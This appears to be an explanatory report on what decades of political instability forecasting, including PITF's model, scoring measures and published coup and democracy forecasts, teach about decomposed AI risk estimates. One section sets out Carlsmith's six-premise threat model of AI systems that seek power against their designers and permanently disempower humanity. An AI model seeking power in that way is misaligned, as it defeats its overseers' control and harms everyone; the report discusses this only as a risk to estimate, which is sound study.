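# What Decades of Political Instability Forecasting Teach About Building Decomposed AI Risk Models

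## What are instability forecasts and decomposed AI risk models?

A political instability forecast is an estimate of how likely a country is to fall into civil war, lose its democracy or have its government collapse within a stated period, usually a year or two. Researchers make these forecasts by fitting a statistical model to decades of data on many countries and then applying the model to current data. A decomposed AI risk model is an estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Its maker lists the steps that would lead to the catastrophe, gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities.

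Both kinds of estimate concern rare, severe events and rest on thin evidence. But instability forecasters have been able to compare their estimates with three decades of wars, coups and quiet years, while no AI catastrophe has occurred. The forecasters' record is therefore one of the few sources of evidence on how such estimates go wrong.

### What counts as political instability

A forecast can be checked only if there is a rule for deciding whether the event happened. The most important rules for this report come from *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010), which sets out the field's leading model. These rules cover every country with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003.

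They define a civil war as a conflict involving state forces that kills at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year, so the data exclude a rebellion that ends after killing 900 people. A war starts in the first year with at least 100 deaths and ends after three consecutive years below that number.

An adverse regime change is a sudden, major turn for the worse in a country's political institutions. Most cases are moves from democracy towards authoritarian rule. The researchers identify these by a fall of six or more points within three years on the Polity scale, which has 21 points and runs from full autocracy to full democracy. The term also covers state collapse, as in Somalia in the early 1990s; revolutionary takeovers, such as Iran's in 1979; and violent or contested break-ups, such as Yugoslavia's in 1991. It excludes peaceful changes, such as Spain's transition to democracy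 after Franco and the negotiated division of Czechoslovakia in 1993.

Genocide and politicide are sustained efforts by a state or its agents to destroy a group. Victims of genocide share an ethnic, religious or other communal identity, as in Rwanda, while victims of politicide share an opposition to the regime, as in Chile from 1973 to 1976. These campaigns often kill fewer people than civil wars and almost always follow another kind of instability.

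Goldstone and colleagues merge events in the same country into a single episode if they overlap or follow one another less than five years apart. This leaves 141 episodes, of which 71 combine several kinds of event, 44 are adverse regime changes alone, 25 are ethnic or revolutionary wars alone and one is an isolated politicide. A Task Force briefing summarised on the Wilson Center's *Political Instability Task Force* page gave a count of more than 250 instances between 1955 and 2002, and merging probably explains most of the gap.

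The usual unit of data is the country-year, one country observed in one year. Forecasters mostly try to predict the onset of instability, the start of an episode in a previously stable country. This is harder than predicting that an ongoing war will continue. The 141 onsets occurred in about 7,500 country-years, a base rate (the frequency of the event among all comparable cases) of 1.9%.

### From one task force to many warning systems

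The field's central project began with a request from US Vice President Al Gore in 1994. In response, according to the Wilson Center's *ECSP Report 5*, the CIA set up the State Failure Task Force, a group of independent researchers. They examined demographic, economic, environmental and political indicators covering 40 years to find what distinguished states that failed from those that averted crises.

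The group later became the Political Instability Task Force (PITF), still funded by the CIA. By its fourth phase, it was looking for factors that raise a country's risk over the next six months to two years. This work produced the 2010 global model, which uses four variables to identify countries at risk two years ahead. According to its *Political Instability Task Force* page, George Mason University housed the project's data and analysis until 2012, when the political scientist Jack Goldstone left the Task Force. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the Polity scores, lost its US government funding through PITF on 29 February 2020, after a PITF consultant developed an algorithm for assigning the scores automatically. The centre then delayed its updates, which shows that even a simple model depends on someone continuing to collect its inputs.

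PITF was one of several government forecasting efforts. *Estimating State Instability* (2012), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, also lists two US Army systems, including the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System. According to EUISS, the EU's security research institute, the European Union begins its yearly review of conflict risks with a statistical index called the Global Conflict Risk Index.

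Several newer systems publish their forecasts publicly. The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum with Dartmouth College, has issued a global assessment every year since 2014, according to its report *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25*. It ranks more than 160 countries by their risk of a new mass killing. VIEWS, a system from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), began publishing forecasts in July 2018 (Hegre 2020). According to PRIO's *VIEWS* page, it makes monthly predictions of how many people will die in conflicts involving a state, from one to 36 months ahead.

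These systems do not all forecast the same thing. Some rank countries by their risk of mass killing and others predict the number of battle deaths, and a country can rank high on one measure but not the other. Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024), in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, found that the systems' key parameters vary considerably but the countries they place at highest risk largely overlap. This overlap is weak evidence that the systems are right, since models built on similar public data tend to share mistakes. Testing their accuracy requires a method for scoring forecasts against outcomes.

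### How to score forecasts of rare events

Suppose a model has covered 1,000 country-years, and an onset followed in 20 of them. These numbers are invented, but the 2% base rate is close to the real one. The model flags 100 of the country-years and gives each a 15% probability of onset. It gives each of the other 900 a probability of 0.5%.

| Group | Stated probability | Country-years | Onset followed | No onset followed |
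|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15% | 100 | 16 | 84 |
| Not flagged | 0.5% | 900 | 4 | 896 |
| All | | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

Recall is the share of actual onsets that the model flagged, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which an onset followed, here 16 of 100, or 16%. The other 84 flags were false alarms. Flagging more countries usually raises recall but lowers precision, because the forecaster misses fewer onsets and raises more false alarms. How many countries to flag depends on how much harm a missed onset does compared with a false alarm.

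Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is nearly worthless here, though most people would think of it first. When events are this rare, it mostly rewards a forecaster for never raising an alarm. The model classifies 912 of the 1,000 cases correctly (the 16 onsets it flagged and the 896 quiet years it did not), so its accuracy is 91.2%. A model that always predicts peace would be right in 980 cases, an accuracy of 98%, but it would have no practical use because it would miss every onset, giving it a recall of zero.

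Published claims of accuracy therefore need careful reading. PITF's model is known for an accuracy of over 80%. Goldstone (2008), in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, explains that a figure of that kind is the average of two shares, the share of crises that the model placed in its at-risk group and the share of stable countries that it placed in the other group. In the invented table those shares are 80% and 91.4%, so the model scores about 86%. Predicting peace everywhere would score only 50%, the average of zero and 100, which makes this a much fairer measure than plain accuracy. But only 16% of the at-risk countries in the table went on to have a crisis, and a casual reader is likely to take an accuracy of 80% to mean that 80% of them did.

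Unlike recall and precision, AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on where the forecaster draws the line between flagged and unflagged cases. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen onset case above a randomly chosen non-onset case, with ties counting as half. In the table, the onset case has the higher probability in about 73% of such pairs, the two tie in 25%, and the onset case has the lower probability in the remaining 2%, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

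A model can have a high AUC and still produce many false alarms. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.93 over a 36-month forecasting window for a model that uses only past patterns of conflict. The same forecasts have an average precision (roughly, precision averaged over every possible cut-off) of 0.27. That is not a bad result, since a random ranking would score about the base rate and only the best combined forecast from VIEWS did slightly better. But AUC compares one onset with one non-onset at a time, so it doesn't show how far non-onsets outnumber onsets, which affects how many false alarms end up on a list of countries to watch.

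Of these measures, only the Brier score and the measure after it use the probabilities themselves. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 for an onset and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A flagged case with an onset contributes (1 − 0.15)², or 0.7225, and a flagged case without one contributes 0.15², or 0.0225. The model's average over all 1,000 cases is 0.0174, compared with 0.0200 for a flat forecast of zero and 0.0196 for giving every country the 2% base rate. When events are rare, almost any cautious forecast gets a tiny Brier score, so the score is meaningful only when compared with that of a simple benchmark on the same cases.

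Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The invented model is well calibrated, since onsets followed in 16% of the cases it gave a 15% probability and in 0.44% of the cases it gave 0.5%. If it had instead given the flagged cases 60% and the rest 2%, its ranking, recall, precision and AUC would be the same. But the probabilities would imply 78 onsets when only 20 occurred, and the Brier score would rise to 0.037, which is worse than the score for predicting peace everywhere.

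A model can therefore rank countries well by risk while being far off about the level of risk in any of them. The ranking may be enough for a government deciding where to send diplomats. An AI risk model usually gives a single probability for a single world, so there is nothing to rank. Its users need calibration, which can't be judged from one outcome.

### The chain rule and Carlsmith's six premises

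Decomposed models rest on a basic result in probability theory, the chain rule. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each number after the first has to be a component probability, which is the probability of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of a disputed election this year. If the election is disputed, there is a 30% chance of mass protest, and if both happen, there is a 20% chance that the government falls. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.6%. Mass protest in an ordinary year might have a probability of only 5%. An analyst who used that figure instead of 30% would get 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of six, because mass protest is much more likely after a disputed election.

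If the component probabilities are right, their product is the right probability for that sequence of events. It does not include the chance that a government falls some other way, such as through a coup in a year without an election.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applied the rule to AI. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, about the danger that people build AI systems that try to gain power over humans, and lose control of them. These systems beat the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. The argument has six premises, all covering the period up to 2070.

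| Premise, in brief | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes feasible, technically and in cost | 0.65 | 65% |
| 2. People have strong reasons to build them | 0.80 | 52% |
| 3. Making versions that would not seek power against their designers' wishes is much harder than making versions that would, but that still look attractive enough to use | 0.40 | 20.8% |
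| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause great harm, on the order of $1 trillion or more | 0.65 | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has lost power for good | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss drastically and lastingly reduces the value of humanity's future | 0.95 | 5.1% |

In full, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 comes to about 5%.

The numbers are judgements, and some have more support than others. For the first premise, Carlsmith relies on a personal forecast of AI progress, informed by other investigations at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion, and invites readers to substitute their own figure. The 20% doubt about the second comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems, without plans or broad awareness, could do most of the valuable work. Carlsmith discusses the third at length but still finds it especially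 hard to think about. The main grounds for hope on the fourth are that smaller failures would serve as warnings and that companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar accidents. The fifth stays at 0.40 because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the defeat of humanity. Carlsmith admits to having given the sixth little thought.

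Carlsmith asks readers not to rely heavily on these estimates. Multiplying low-end figures for the premises gives roughly 1%, while high-end figures give roughly 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were foremost in his mind. The product is a lower bound on the risk, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. There is a separate dispute over whether people can multiply judgements like these without systematic error.

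In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%. The note does not give new figures for the six premises, so a reader cannot tell which of them changed. Very different changes of mind could produce a total above 10%: raising the third and fifth premises from 0.40 to 0.60 would give 11.6%, while raising the third alone to 0.80 would give 10.3%.

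## How was the leading instability model built, and did its accuracy last?

PITF's global model can be checked much more rigorously than Carlsmith's estimate, because Goldstone and colleagues posted their data online, with a list of the country-years that the model classified correctly and incorrectly. In the original paper's test decade, 86% of instability onsets occurred in the fifth of countries that the model ranked as most at risk. When other researchers later ran the model on more recent years, it did relatively poorly.

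### Comparing unstable countries with stable ones

To build the model, Goldstone and colleagues started with the 141 episodes of instability from 1955 to 2003. They wanted to see what each country looked like two years before its crisis, but they had no reliable data from that point for 24 episodes. Twenty of these began before the country was independent or within two years of independence, and the other four began before 1955. That left 117 onsets.

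To find out what set these countries apart, the researchers used the case-control method. Medical researchers use it to study rare diseases by comparing each patient with a few similar people who stayed healthy. Here, each onset was matched with three controls, drawn at random from stable countries in the same region. For an onset in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, the controls were three sub-Saharan countries that had stayed stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and the data for all four countries came from 1967. Without this matching, the comparison would partly have shown how Africa differs from Europe. The researchers drew three sets of 351 controls and tested every candidate model on all of them, so that no variable was included because of a single chance draw.

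Requiring seven quiet years of every control leaves out countries that were close to trouble, which are the hardest to classify. A forecaster also can't know which countries will stay quiet for another four years. Accuracy within these samples therefore probably overstates how accurate the model would be in actual forecasting.

### From four variables to a ranking

Goldstone and colleagues analysed the matched sets with conditional logistic regression. Each country gets a score, s, which is the sum of its values on the variables, each multiplied by a weight. If one country in a set of four had an onset, the model's probability that it was country 1 is:

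exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)]

Here exp(s) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. The fitting procedure finds the weights that make the actual onset countries as probable as possible across all the sets. Anything the four countries in a set share, such as being in West Africa in a bad year, adds the same amount to each of their scores and cancels out.

The researchers tried many variables and kept the four that helped to separate onsets from controls. They dropped the rest, including some that were statistically significant but made no appreciable difference to accuracy. In the table, the odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of an onset rise, with the other variables held equal. For events this rare, odds and probabilities are almost the same.

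| Variable | Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 36.9 | 13.5 to 101 |
| | Partial autocracy, against full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5 to 16 |
| | Partial democracy without factionalism, against full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2 to 18 |
| | Full democracy, against full autocracy | 2.7 | 0.7 to 10 |
| Infant mortality | 75th percentile, against 25th | 6.6 | 2.9 to 15 |
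| Conflict among neighbours | Armed conflict in four or more bordering states, against fewer | 22.0 | 3.4 to 142 |
| State-led discrimination | High discrimination against at least one minority, against none at that level | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

Regime type is by far the strongest of the four variables. Its categories combine how openly a country selects its chief executive with how competitive its political participation is, both taken from the Polity scale. A partial democracy elects its chief executive competitively, but its elections are not fully free and fair or its politics are not fully open. Factionalism means that polarised blocs pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s. In a matched set of four otherwise identical countries, one a partial democracy with factionalism and three full autocracies, the model gives the partial democracy a probability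 of 36.9 / (36.9 + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 92%, of being the country that had the onset.

The intervals are wide because there are few cases. Only 11 of the 117 onsets happened in countries with conflict in four or more neighbouring states, so the true odds ratio for that variable could plausibly be 4 or 100.

In the matched samples, the model correctly classified about 80% of onsets and 82% of controls, using a cut-off that the researchers set to make the two error rates as equal as possible. Accuracy fell only to 75% when they used data from four years before the onset instead of two. This suggests that the model mostly detects long-standing weakness and is little help in predicting when a crisis will come. The timing of onsets among countries that entered the top tenth of risk also suggests this. Nearly half were estimated to have an onset within five years and nearly 70% within ten, so about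 30% went a decade without one.

### The test on 1995–2004

Goldstone and colleagues then tested how well an analyst using this model would have done from 1994 onwards. The analyst would estimate the weights from the sample data up to 1994, apply them to every country's figures for 1993 and rank the countries by their risk for 1995. The analyst would then add the data for 1995, re-estimate the weights and use the 1994 figures to rank countries for 1996, and so on until 2004. The researchers switched from conditional to ordinary logistic regression for this test, because the conditional form only compares countries within a matched set, and they corrected for the inflated share of onsets in their samples.

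The test covered all countries with more than 500,000 people, except those less than two years old or already in an episode of instability.

| Position in the ranking | Onset followed | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Other four-fifths | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| All | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model identified 18 of the 21 onsets, a recall of 85.7%, and ranked 14 of them in the top tenth. Of the three it missed, it ranked one in the second fifth and two in the middle fifth. Precision was 18 of 251, or about 7%, so 93% of the flags were false alarms. The base rate was 21 in 1,246, or about 1.7%, so a flagged country was still about four times as likely as the average country to have an onset, and 24 times as likely as an unflagged one.

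Goldstone and colleagues also report that the model classified 81% of the stable country-years correctly, but the evidence of its skill is that it caught 18 of the 21 onsets. Onsets are so rare that flagging any fifth of all cases would leave about four-fifths of the stable ones unflagged. With 251 flags, the model would have classified 79.5% of the stable country-years correctly if it had missed every onset and 81.2% if it had caught them all.

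A more serious misreading of the matched samples is to treat their onset rate among high-risk countries as the real-world rate. In those samples, 87% of the country-years in the top tenth of risk went on to an onset, but onsets made up a quarter of the samples, compared with less than 2% of real country-years. In the 1995–2004 test, the top tenth of the world ranking contained 14 onsets in roughly 125 country-years, or about 11%. Yet in the 2008 guidance for policymakers, Goldstone gives the sample figure as roughly 90% and advises analysts to begin by accepting the model's forecast when a country is in the highest tenth. An analyst who followed that advice for countries in the top tenth of the world ranking would have been wrong about nine times out of ten.

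Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on the cost of acting on them. *Making useful conflict predictions* (Kennedy, 2015) calculated that PITF's cut-off implicitly assumes that intervening in a state that is going to fail costs about 7.7% as much as not intervening. This matches the ratio of 18 caught onsets to 233 false alarms in the table. A diplomatic mission may well cost that little compared with a civil war, but a peacekeeping force probably costs more. Kennedy concluded that forecasters still had much work to do, especially in reducing false positives. The same comparison of methods found that case-control sampling didn't measurably improve prediction.

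### How independent the test was

An out-of-sample test uses cases that played no part in choosing or fitting the model. Goldstone and colleagues describe their test as out-of-sample, which is nearly right for the weights, since each year's ranking used weights estimated only from earlier years. But they chose the four variables by searching data from 1955 to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets in the test. An analyst in 1994 could not have had this model, because the researchers chose its variables after seeing how most of the following decade turned out.

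The search also influenced how variables were defined. The researchers tried several measures of conflict among neighbours, including simple counts and other thresholds, and chose "four or more" because it gave the greatest accuracy. The ranking for 1996 relied on country data from 1994, as a two-year forecast should, but its weights drew on outcomes from 1995, which nobody could have known two years ahead. This is a smaller problem than the choice of variables, because one extra year of outcomes can hardly have changed the weights much.

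Only four onsets were new to the researchers, who identified them while updating their data in 2006: Guinea in 2000, and Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004. The model had ranked three of the four in the top fifth. A random ranking would do that well only about 3% of the time, so this is some evidence of skill. But it gives very little indication of how much, because three hits in four are compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

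Another doubt concerns factionalism, the model's most powerful predictor. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that Polity's coders treat low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, as one sign of factionalism, so the model would partly be forecasting violence from violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding direct measures of civil violence and protest to the model, and neither the odds ratios for regime type nor overall accuracy changed significantly. This is a good answer to Vreeland's objection as stated, but it leaves open whether coders are quicker to see factionalism in a country's past when they know the country later became unstable.

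### How the model did on later years

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) reassessed the model over time, including years after those in the original test. The model's predictive power varied substantially. It was highest in 1995–2004, the decade of the original test, and relatively poor in the more recent period.

With so few onsets, we should expect measured recall to vary somewhat. If a decade has 20 onsets and the model's true recall in the top fifth of its ranking is 80%, chance alone could produce a measured recall from 60% to 95% (12 to 19 onsets). A random ranking would catch about four.

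The model's reputation rests on the decade in which it did best, so the recent years are not necessarily the exception. The search for variables cannot fully explain that peak, because it covered every decade from 1955 and should have raised the model's accuracy in all of them. Some of the peak was probably luck. Testing a model on a single decade gives only one of a range of possible results, and in this case it was the best of them.

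Having so few onsets also makes it hard to tell which relationships have changed. Refitting the model to 20 onsets instead of 117 would increase the uncertainty around each weight by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of 117/20. By this rough estimate, infant mortality, conflict among neighbours and discrimination would all lose statistical significance even if the underlying relationships had not changed. Only factional partial democracy would probably remain significant, because its original effect was so large.

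Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings, which began in late 2010, do not fully explain the decline. The uprisings were an obvious possible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the model treats full autocracy as the safest type of regime.

They found similar problems with two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of the onset and continuation of armed conflict. Chenoweth had built the model of uprisings with Jay Ulfelder, who had also helped build PITF's model, so the criticism came partly from within the field's small group of model builders.

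### Why the accuracy fell

Poor data could produce a drop like this even if the causes of instability hadn't changed. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, point out that nobody has updated the discrimination variable since 2009. The model uses two-year-old figures, so every onset after 2011 needs a discrimination value that was carried forward or filled in. But discrimination was the weakest of the four variables, so outdated values for it can't account for much of the drop.

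The record of outcomes has changed too. The Political Instability Task Force's *Problem Set Codebook* describes a review that was finished in January 2001 and substantially changed which cases counted as instability and how the data described them. Goldstone and colleagues assembled their final data after that review, so it can't explain a later drop in accuracy. A new organisation took over the data in August 2010, but Baillie and colleagues judge that the criteria have stayed consistent, with the original researchers overseeing later updates.

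Yearly data can also go out of date before the year is over. Goldstone gives the example of Thailand, which the model rated as stable under Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra because its 2005 data listed the country as a full democracy. The boycotted election of April 2006 made that label wrong, and a military coup followed. But such errors must have been about as common in the 1990s, when the model did well.

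A second possibility is that the model always lacked something important. From 1970 to 1994 it kept wrongly predicting instability in The Gambia, a poor country with a risky type of regime that remained a stable democracy. Goldstone attributes this stability to smuggling. The Gambia was the only country in its region outside a French-backed currency zone, and both the government and most of the population gained from the cross-border trade this created. Senegal closed its border in 1993, France devalued the regional currency by half in January 1994, and the Gambian army seized power that July. None of the model's four variables captured the trade or its end.

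Goldstone argues that country-specific factors like this, together with imperfect data and unpredictable triggers such as assassinations, will keep most forecasting models from exceeding 80–85% accuracy. This convincingly explains why there is a ceiling, but not why a model that had reached it would then get worse. That decline would require the missing factors to have become more important after 2004, because a model that omits a cause looks sound as long as that cause holds steady.

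At that point the explanation becomes one of drift, a change over time in how the predictors relate to the outcome. Bowlsby and colleagues favour this reading and conclude that the drivers of instability are not constant. Baillie and colleagues provide some independent support. They built two simpler models, for onsets within one year and within two, from PITF's regime categories, infant mortality and the number of years since a country's last instability. They chose these variables by testing forecasts made in the years 1975 to 1999, and they re-estimated the weights for each new forecast from a moving window of recent years. Extending the window beyond about 16 or 17 years brought no clear improvement. More data should normally help when events are this rare, so this result suggests that the older decades had become a poor guide to the newer ones.

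Baillie and colleagues' test on 2000–2015 suggests a milder decline. The one-year model's average precision fell from 0.108 to 0.078 and the two-year model's from 0.115 to 0.084. Both scores are within the 95% intervals calculated from the earlier years, which Baillie and colleagues take as a sign that their models will stay reliable. But the intervals are wide. The one-year model's ran from 0.04 to 0.18, so its score could have dropped by more than half and stayed within it. Still, 0.078 is roughly four times what a random ranking would score at a base rate of 2%, so a model that relies heavily on regime type and infant mortality still had some predictive power after 2000 with newly estimated weights.

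This result is somewhat at odds with the relatively poor recent performance that Bowlsby and colleagues found in PITF's model. The dates may explain part of the difference, since the test by Baillie and colleagues includes the last years of the decade when PITF's model performed best. The test also isn't perfectly clean, because it uses regime categories that Goldstone and colleagues devised with data up to 2003.

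The level of risk changed, as well as its causes. Goldstone and colleagues counted 35 onsets from 1965 to 1974 but only 17 from 1995 to 2003, although the number of countries had grown. Baillie and colleagues suggest that this long decline may be why their models tended to predict too many onsets among the countries at highest risk. Such a decline can make every predicted probability too high without changing how the countries rank.

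The most likely explanation is that drift caused most of the drop in accuracy, and that the drop looks steeper because the decade used for testing made the model seem more accurate than it was. The evidence doesn't show precisely how much each contributed.

### What PITF's authors did next

None of the model's authors appears to have published a direct reply to Bowlsby and colleagues, and George Mason University's page on the Task Force still presents the 2010 model as PITF's latest global model. The Monkey Cage's *Forecasting Political Instability* (2012), published before the decline was documented, quotes a summary of a tournament in which Ulfelder compared statistical techniques for forecasting political change around the world. When participants used the same theory and data, most techniques produced similar forecasts. They were generally good at telling high-risk from low-risk cases,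 "but none was very precise". Goldstone and colleagues had also found that neural networks did not improve much on their simple regression. A more sophisticated algorithm would therefore probably not have kept the model accurate after 2004.

The Task Force continued its forecasting work inside the government. According to slides from Parus Analytics, political scientist Philip Schrodt's consultancy, PITF's models had been in active use since about 2005 and made two-year forecasts with an AUC of roughly 0.8. The Task Force still relied mainly on logistic regression and a standard set of variables, but it was shifting to Bayesian methods, which combine prior estimates with new data. An AUC of 0.8 would mean that the models still ranked countries far better than chance, but outsiders would need the forecasts themselves to check them as Bowlsby and colleagues checked the 2010 model. The Center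 for Systemic Peace provides outcome data up to 2018, enough to test the 2010 model on four more years if someone first finds a substitute for the discrimination variable.

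## How have forecasts published in advance turned out?

The public record of forecasts published in advance is short. It suggests that forecasters can identify a group of high-risk countries, but that most of those countries stay calm over the forecast period and that new wars in peaceful places are very hard to foresee. Partway through the largest public competition, a benchmark that repeats the previous year's death counts was in the lead.

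Live forecasts avoid the main weakness of PITF's test on 1995–2004, because nobody can choose variables by looking at events that haven't happened yet. They also reveal problems that tests on old data tend to miss, such as data that arrive late and models that change from one year to the next.

### Coups and revolts, six months ahead

PITF did much of its forecasting inside the government, but it sponsored one series that outsiders can read. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) estimated how likely each country was to have a leader gain or lose power outside its laws and conventions within six months. The researchers counted 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014, in data covering up to 168 countries. About a third were classic military coups, such as Mali's in 2012. Slightly more followed mass protests, as when Romania's prime minister resigned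 the same year.

Their forecast was an ensemble, a weighted average of seven statistical models that each covered one theme, such as protest or financial trouble. On months not used for fitting, the ensemble had an AUC of 0.84. But only eight country-months in that test had an irregular change, against 3,764 that didn't, so a different outcome in one or two country-months could have changed the AUC noticeably.

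The table gives the seven highest probabilities in two of the team's forecasts.

| Rank | April–September 2014 | January–June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ukraine, 28% | Burkina Faso, 5.8% |
| 2 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, 19% | Egypt, 5.5% |
| 3 | Yemen, 10% | Ukraine, 4.4% |
| 4 | Egypt, 7% | India, 3.8% |
| 5 | Thailand, 6% | Somalia, 3.8% |
| 6 | Guinea, 5% | Afghanistan, 3.5% |
| 7 | India, 4% | Nigeria, 3.0% |

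The team delivered the 2014 forecast on 8 May, using data up to March. Its 20 highest probabilities add up to about 1.2, so roughly one of those 20 countries should have had an irregular change. At least one of them, Thailand, did. A court removed the prime minister on 7 May, which Beger and colleagues counted as irregular, and the army seized power later that month. The model had no data from after March, but the court ruling came a day before delivery, so this was not strictly a live success. One event is also far too few to confirm the probabilities, because it would have been unsurprising even if the true probabilities had added up to 0.5 or 3.

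The top probabilities for early 2015 were well above average, even though they look very low. At the 2001–2014 rate, a typical country had about a 1% chance of an irregular change in any six months, so Burkina Faso's probability was nearly six times the average. If all seven probabilities were exactly right and the countries were independent, there was about a 74% chance that none of them would have a change. An official who read the list as predictions would probably have concluded in July that it had failed, even though it could have been perfectly calibrated.

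There is some reason to doubt that it was. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)*, a blog post by the forecasting team, put the expected recall of this seven-country list at 50%. Irregular changes averaged about 1.7 every six months worldwide in 2001–2014, so 50% recall would mean about 0.86 changes among the seven countries, but the forecast probabilities for those countries add up to only 0.30. Unless such changes had become much rarer, either the probabilities were too low or the expected recall was too high.

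### The post-mortem on Yemen

Yemen was not on the 2015 list. Houthi rebels had taken its capital in September 2014, and President Hadi resigned in January 2015, withdrew his resignation in February and fled to Saudi Arabia in March. The forecasters ranked Yemen 33rd of 150 to 160 countries. They had also drawn up a longer list, with 25 more countries, which they expected to raise recall to 75%, but Yemen missed it by one place.

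This forecast was also late. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, report that they issued forecasts every month during 2015, no more than two weeks into each six-month window. But adding data from the 1990s delayed the forecast for January to June, and by the time the team produced it, Yemen already seemed to have had its irregular leadership change. The model used data only through December, so the delay gave it no additional information.

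The team was most puzzled that Yemen had ranked third in the forecast for mid-2014. They reran the models with different data and settings and found that Yemen ranked high only when they left out the 1990s data, used the 2014 versions of the models, and kept some suspicious values for the share of Yemen's population excluded from power. The source for that variable ended in 2010 and put Yemen's share at zero, but an automatic procedure for filling gaps had then raised it to around 20%. The filled-in values also changed from month to month, even though the source records only yearly values. When the team carried the last real value forward instead, Yemen's ranking fell.

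So part of the 2014 forecast's apparent success came from a data error. A tally of hits and misses would have counted the high ranking as a hit. The team found the error only because they had kept the earlier models and could change one input at a time.

In the model's monthly rankings, Yemen jumped to ninth in the September 2014 forecast, after mass protests in August, and then dropped back to around 30th while the crisis deepened. The model picked up the burst of unrest in the news but not the slower deterioration that followed.

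Predictive Heuristics concluded that the case gave little reason to redesign the models. That seems right, since changing a model after every surprise is likely to overfit it. The post also reported that the team's AUC on held-out data was consistently in the high 0.8s, but that they were "just starting to scratch the surface when it comes to precision".

Beger and Ward later published forecasts of coup attempts for 161 countries. They named Thailand, Burundi, Turkey, the Central African Republic and Chad as higher risks for 2017, according to Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017* (2017). CFR's *Myanmar coups are becoming more successful and more sophisticated* (2021) lists one in Zimbabwe among that year's successful coups. Because the forecast probabilities were so low, a coup outside the top five is only weak evidence against the forecast.

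### Forecasts of democratic decline

The Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), a research group that rates political systems around the world, forecasts a more common event, the adverse regime transition. This is a fall of at least one step from one year to the next on V-Dem's four-step scale of liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy and closed autocracy. *Varieties of Forecasts*, which introduced the project, puts the base rate at roughly 4% over any two years.

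V-Dem's *V-Forecast* describes the forecasts for 2022–23, which average three machine-learning models with access to more than 400 variables. In tests on the 2010s, the ensemble had an AUC of 0.85 and an average precision of 0.45, about 11 times the 0.04 that an uninformative forecast would get by giving every country the base rate. The models that Baillie and colleagues built for onsets of instability were only about four times better than an uninformative forecast. Part of the gap may come from the events V-Dem forecasts, because a country just above the boundary between two steps needs only a small decline to count.

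These scores come from simulated forecasts, however. V-Dem trained the models on data up to 2009, used data from 2010 to forecast 2011–12, then moved forward a year and repeated this. The design is sensible, but the researchers ran the test after the outcomes were known, on a later edition of the data than an analyst in 2010 could have had. The scores don't measure how accurate the forecasts for 2022–23 were.

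The base rate in V-Dem's data also varies widely. Depending on the year, between 1.4% and 10% of countries had an adverse transition. Among 169 countries, that is between two and 17, compared with about seven at the long-run average.

Two sets of forecasts made in advance got the overall level wrong in this way. In 2007, Richard Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council used a simple statistical model and UN population projections to forecast the rise and fall of liberal democracies from 2010 to 2020. Cincotta (2021), in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy*, judged the results surprisingly good overall, but the forecasts predicted too much liberalisation in a decade when democracy mostly declined.

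Experts on American democracy erred in the other direction. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* found that they assigned higher probabilities to bad events than the outcomes justified. It proposes replacing each forecast probability with the share of past events given similar probabilities that happened. This correction is sound and easy to apply, but it requires a stock of past forecasts with known outcomes.

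### The VIEWS competitions

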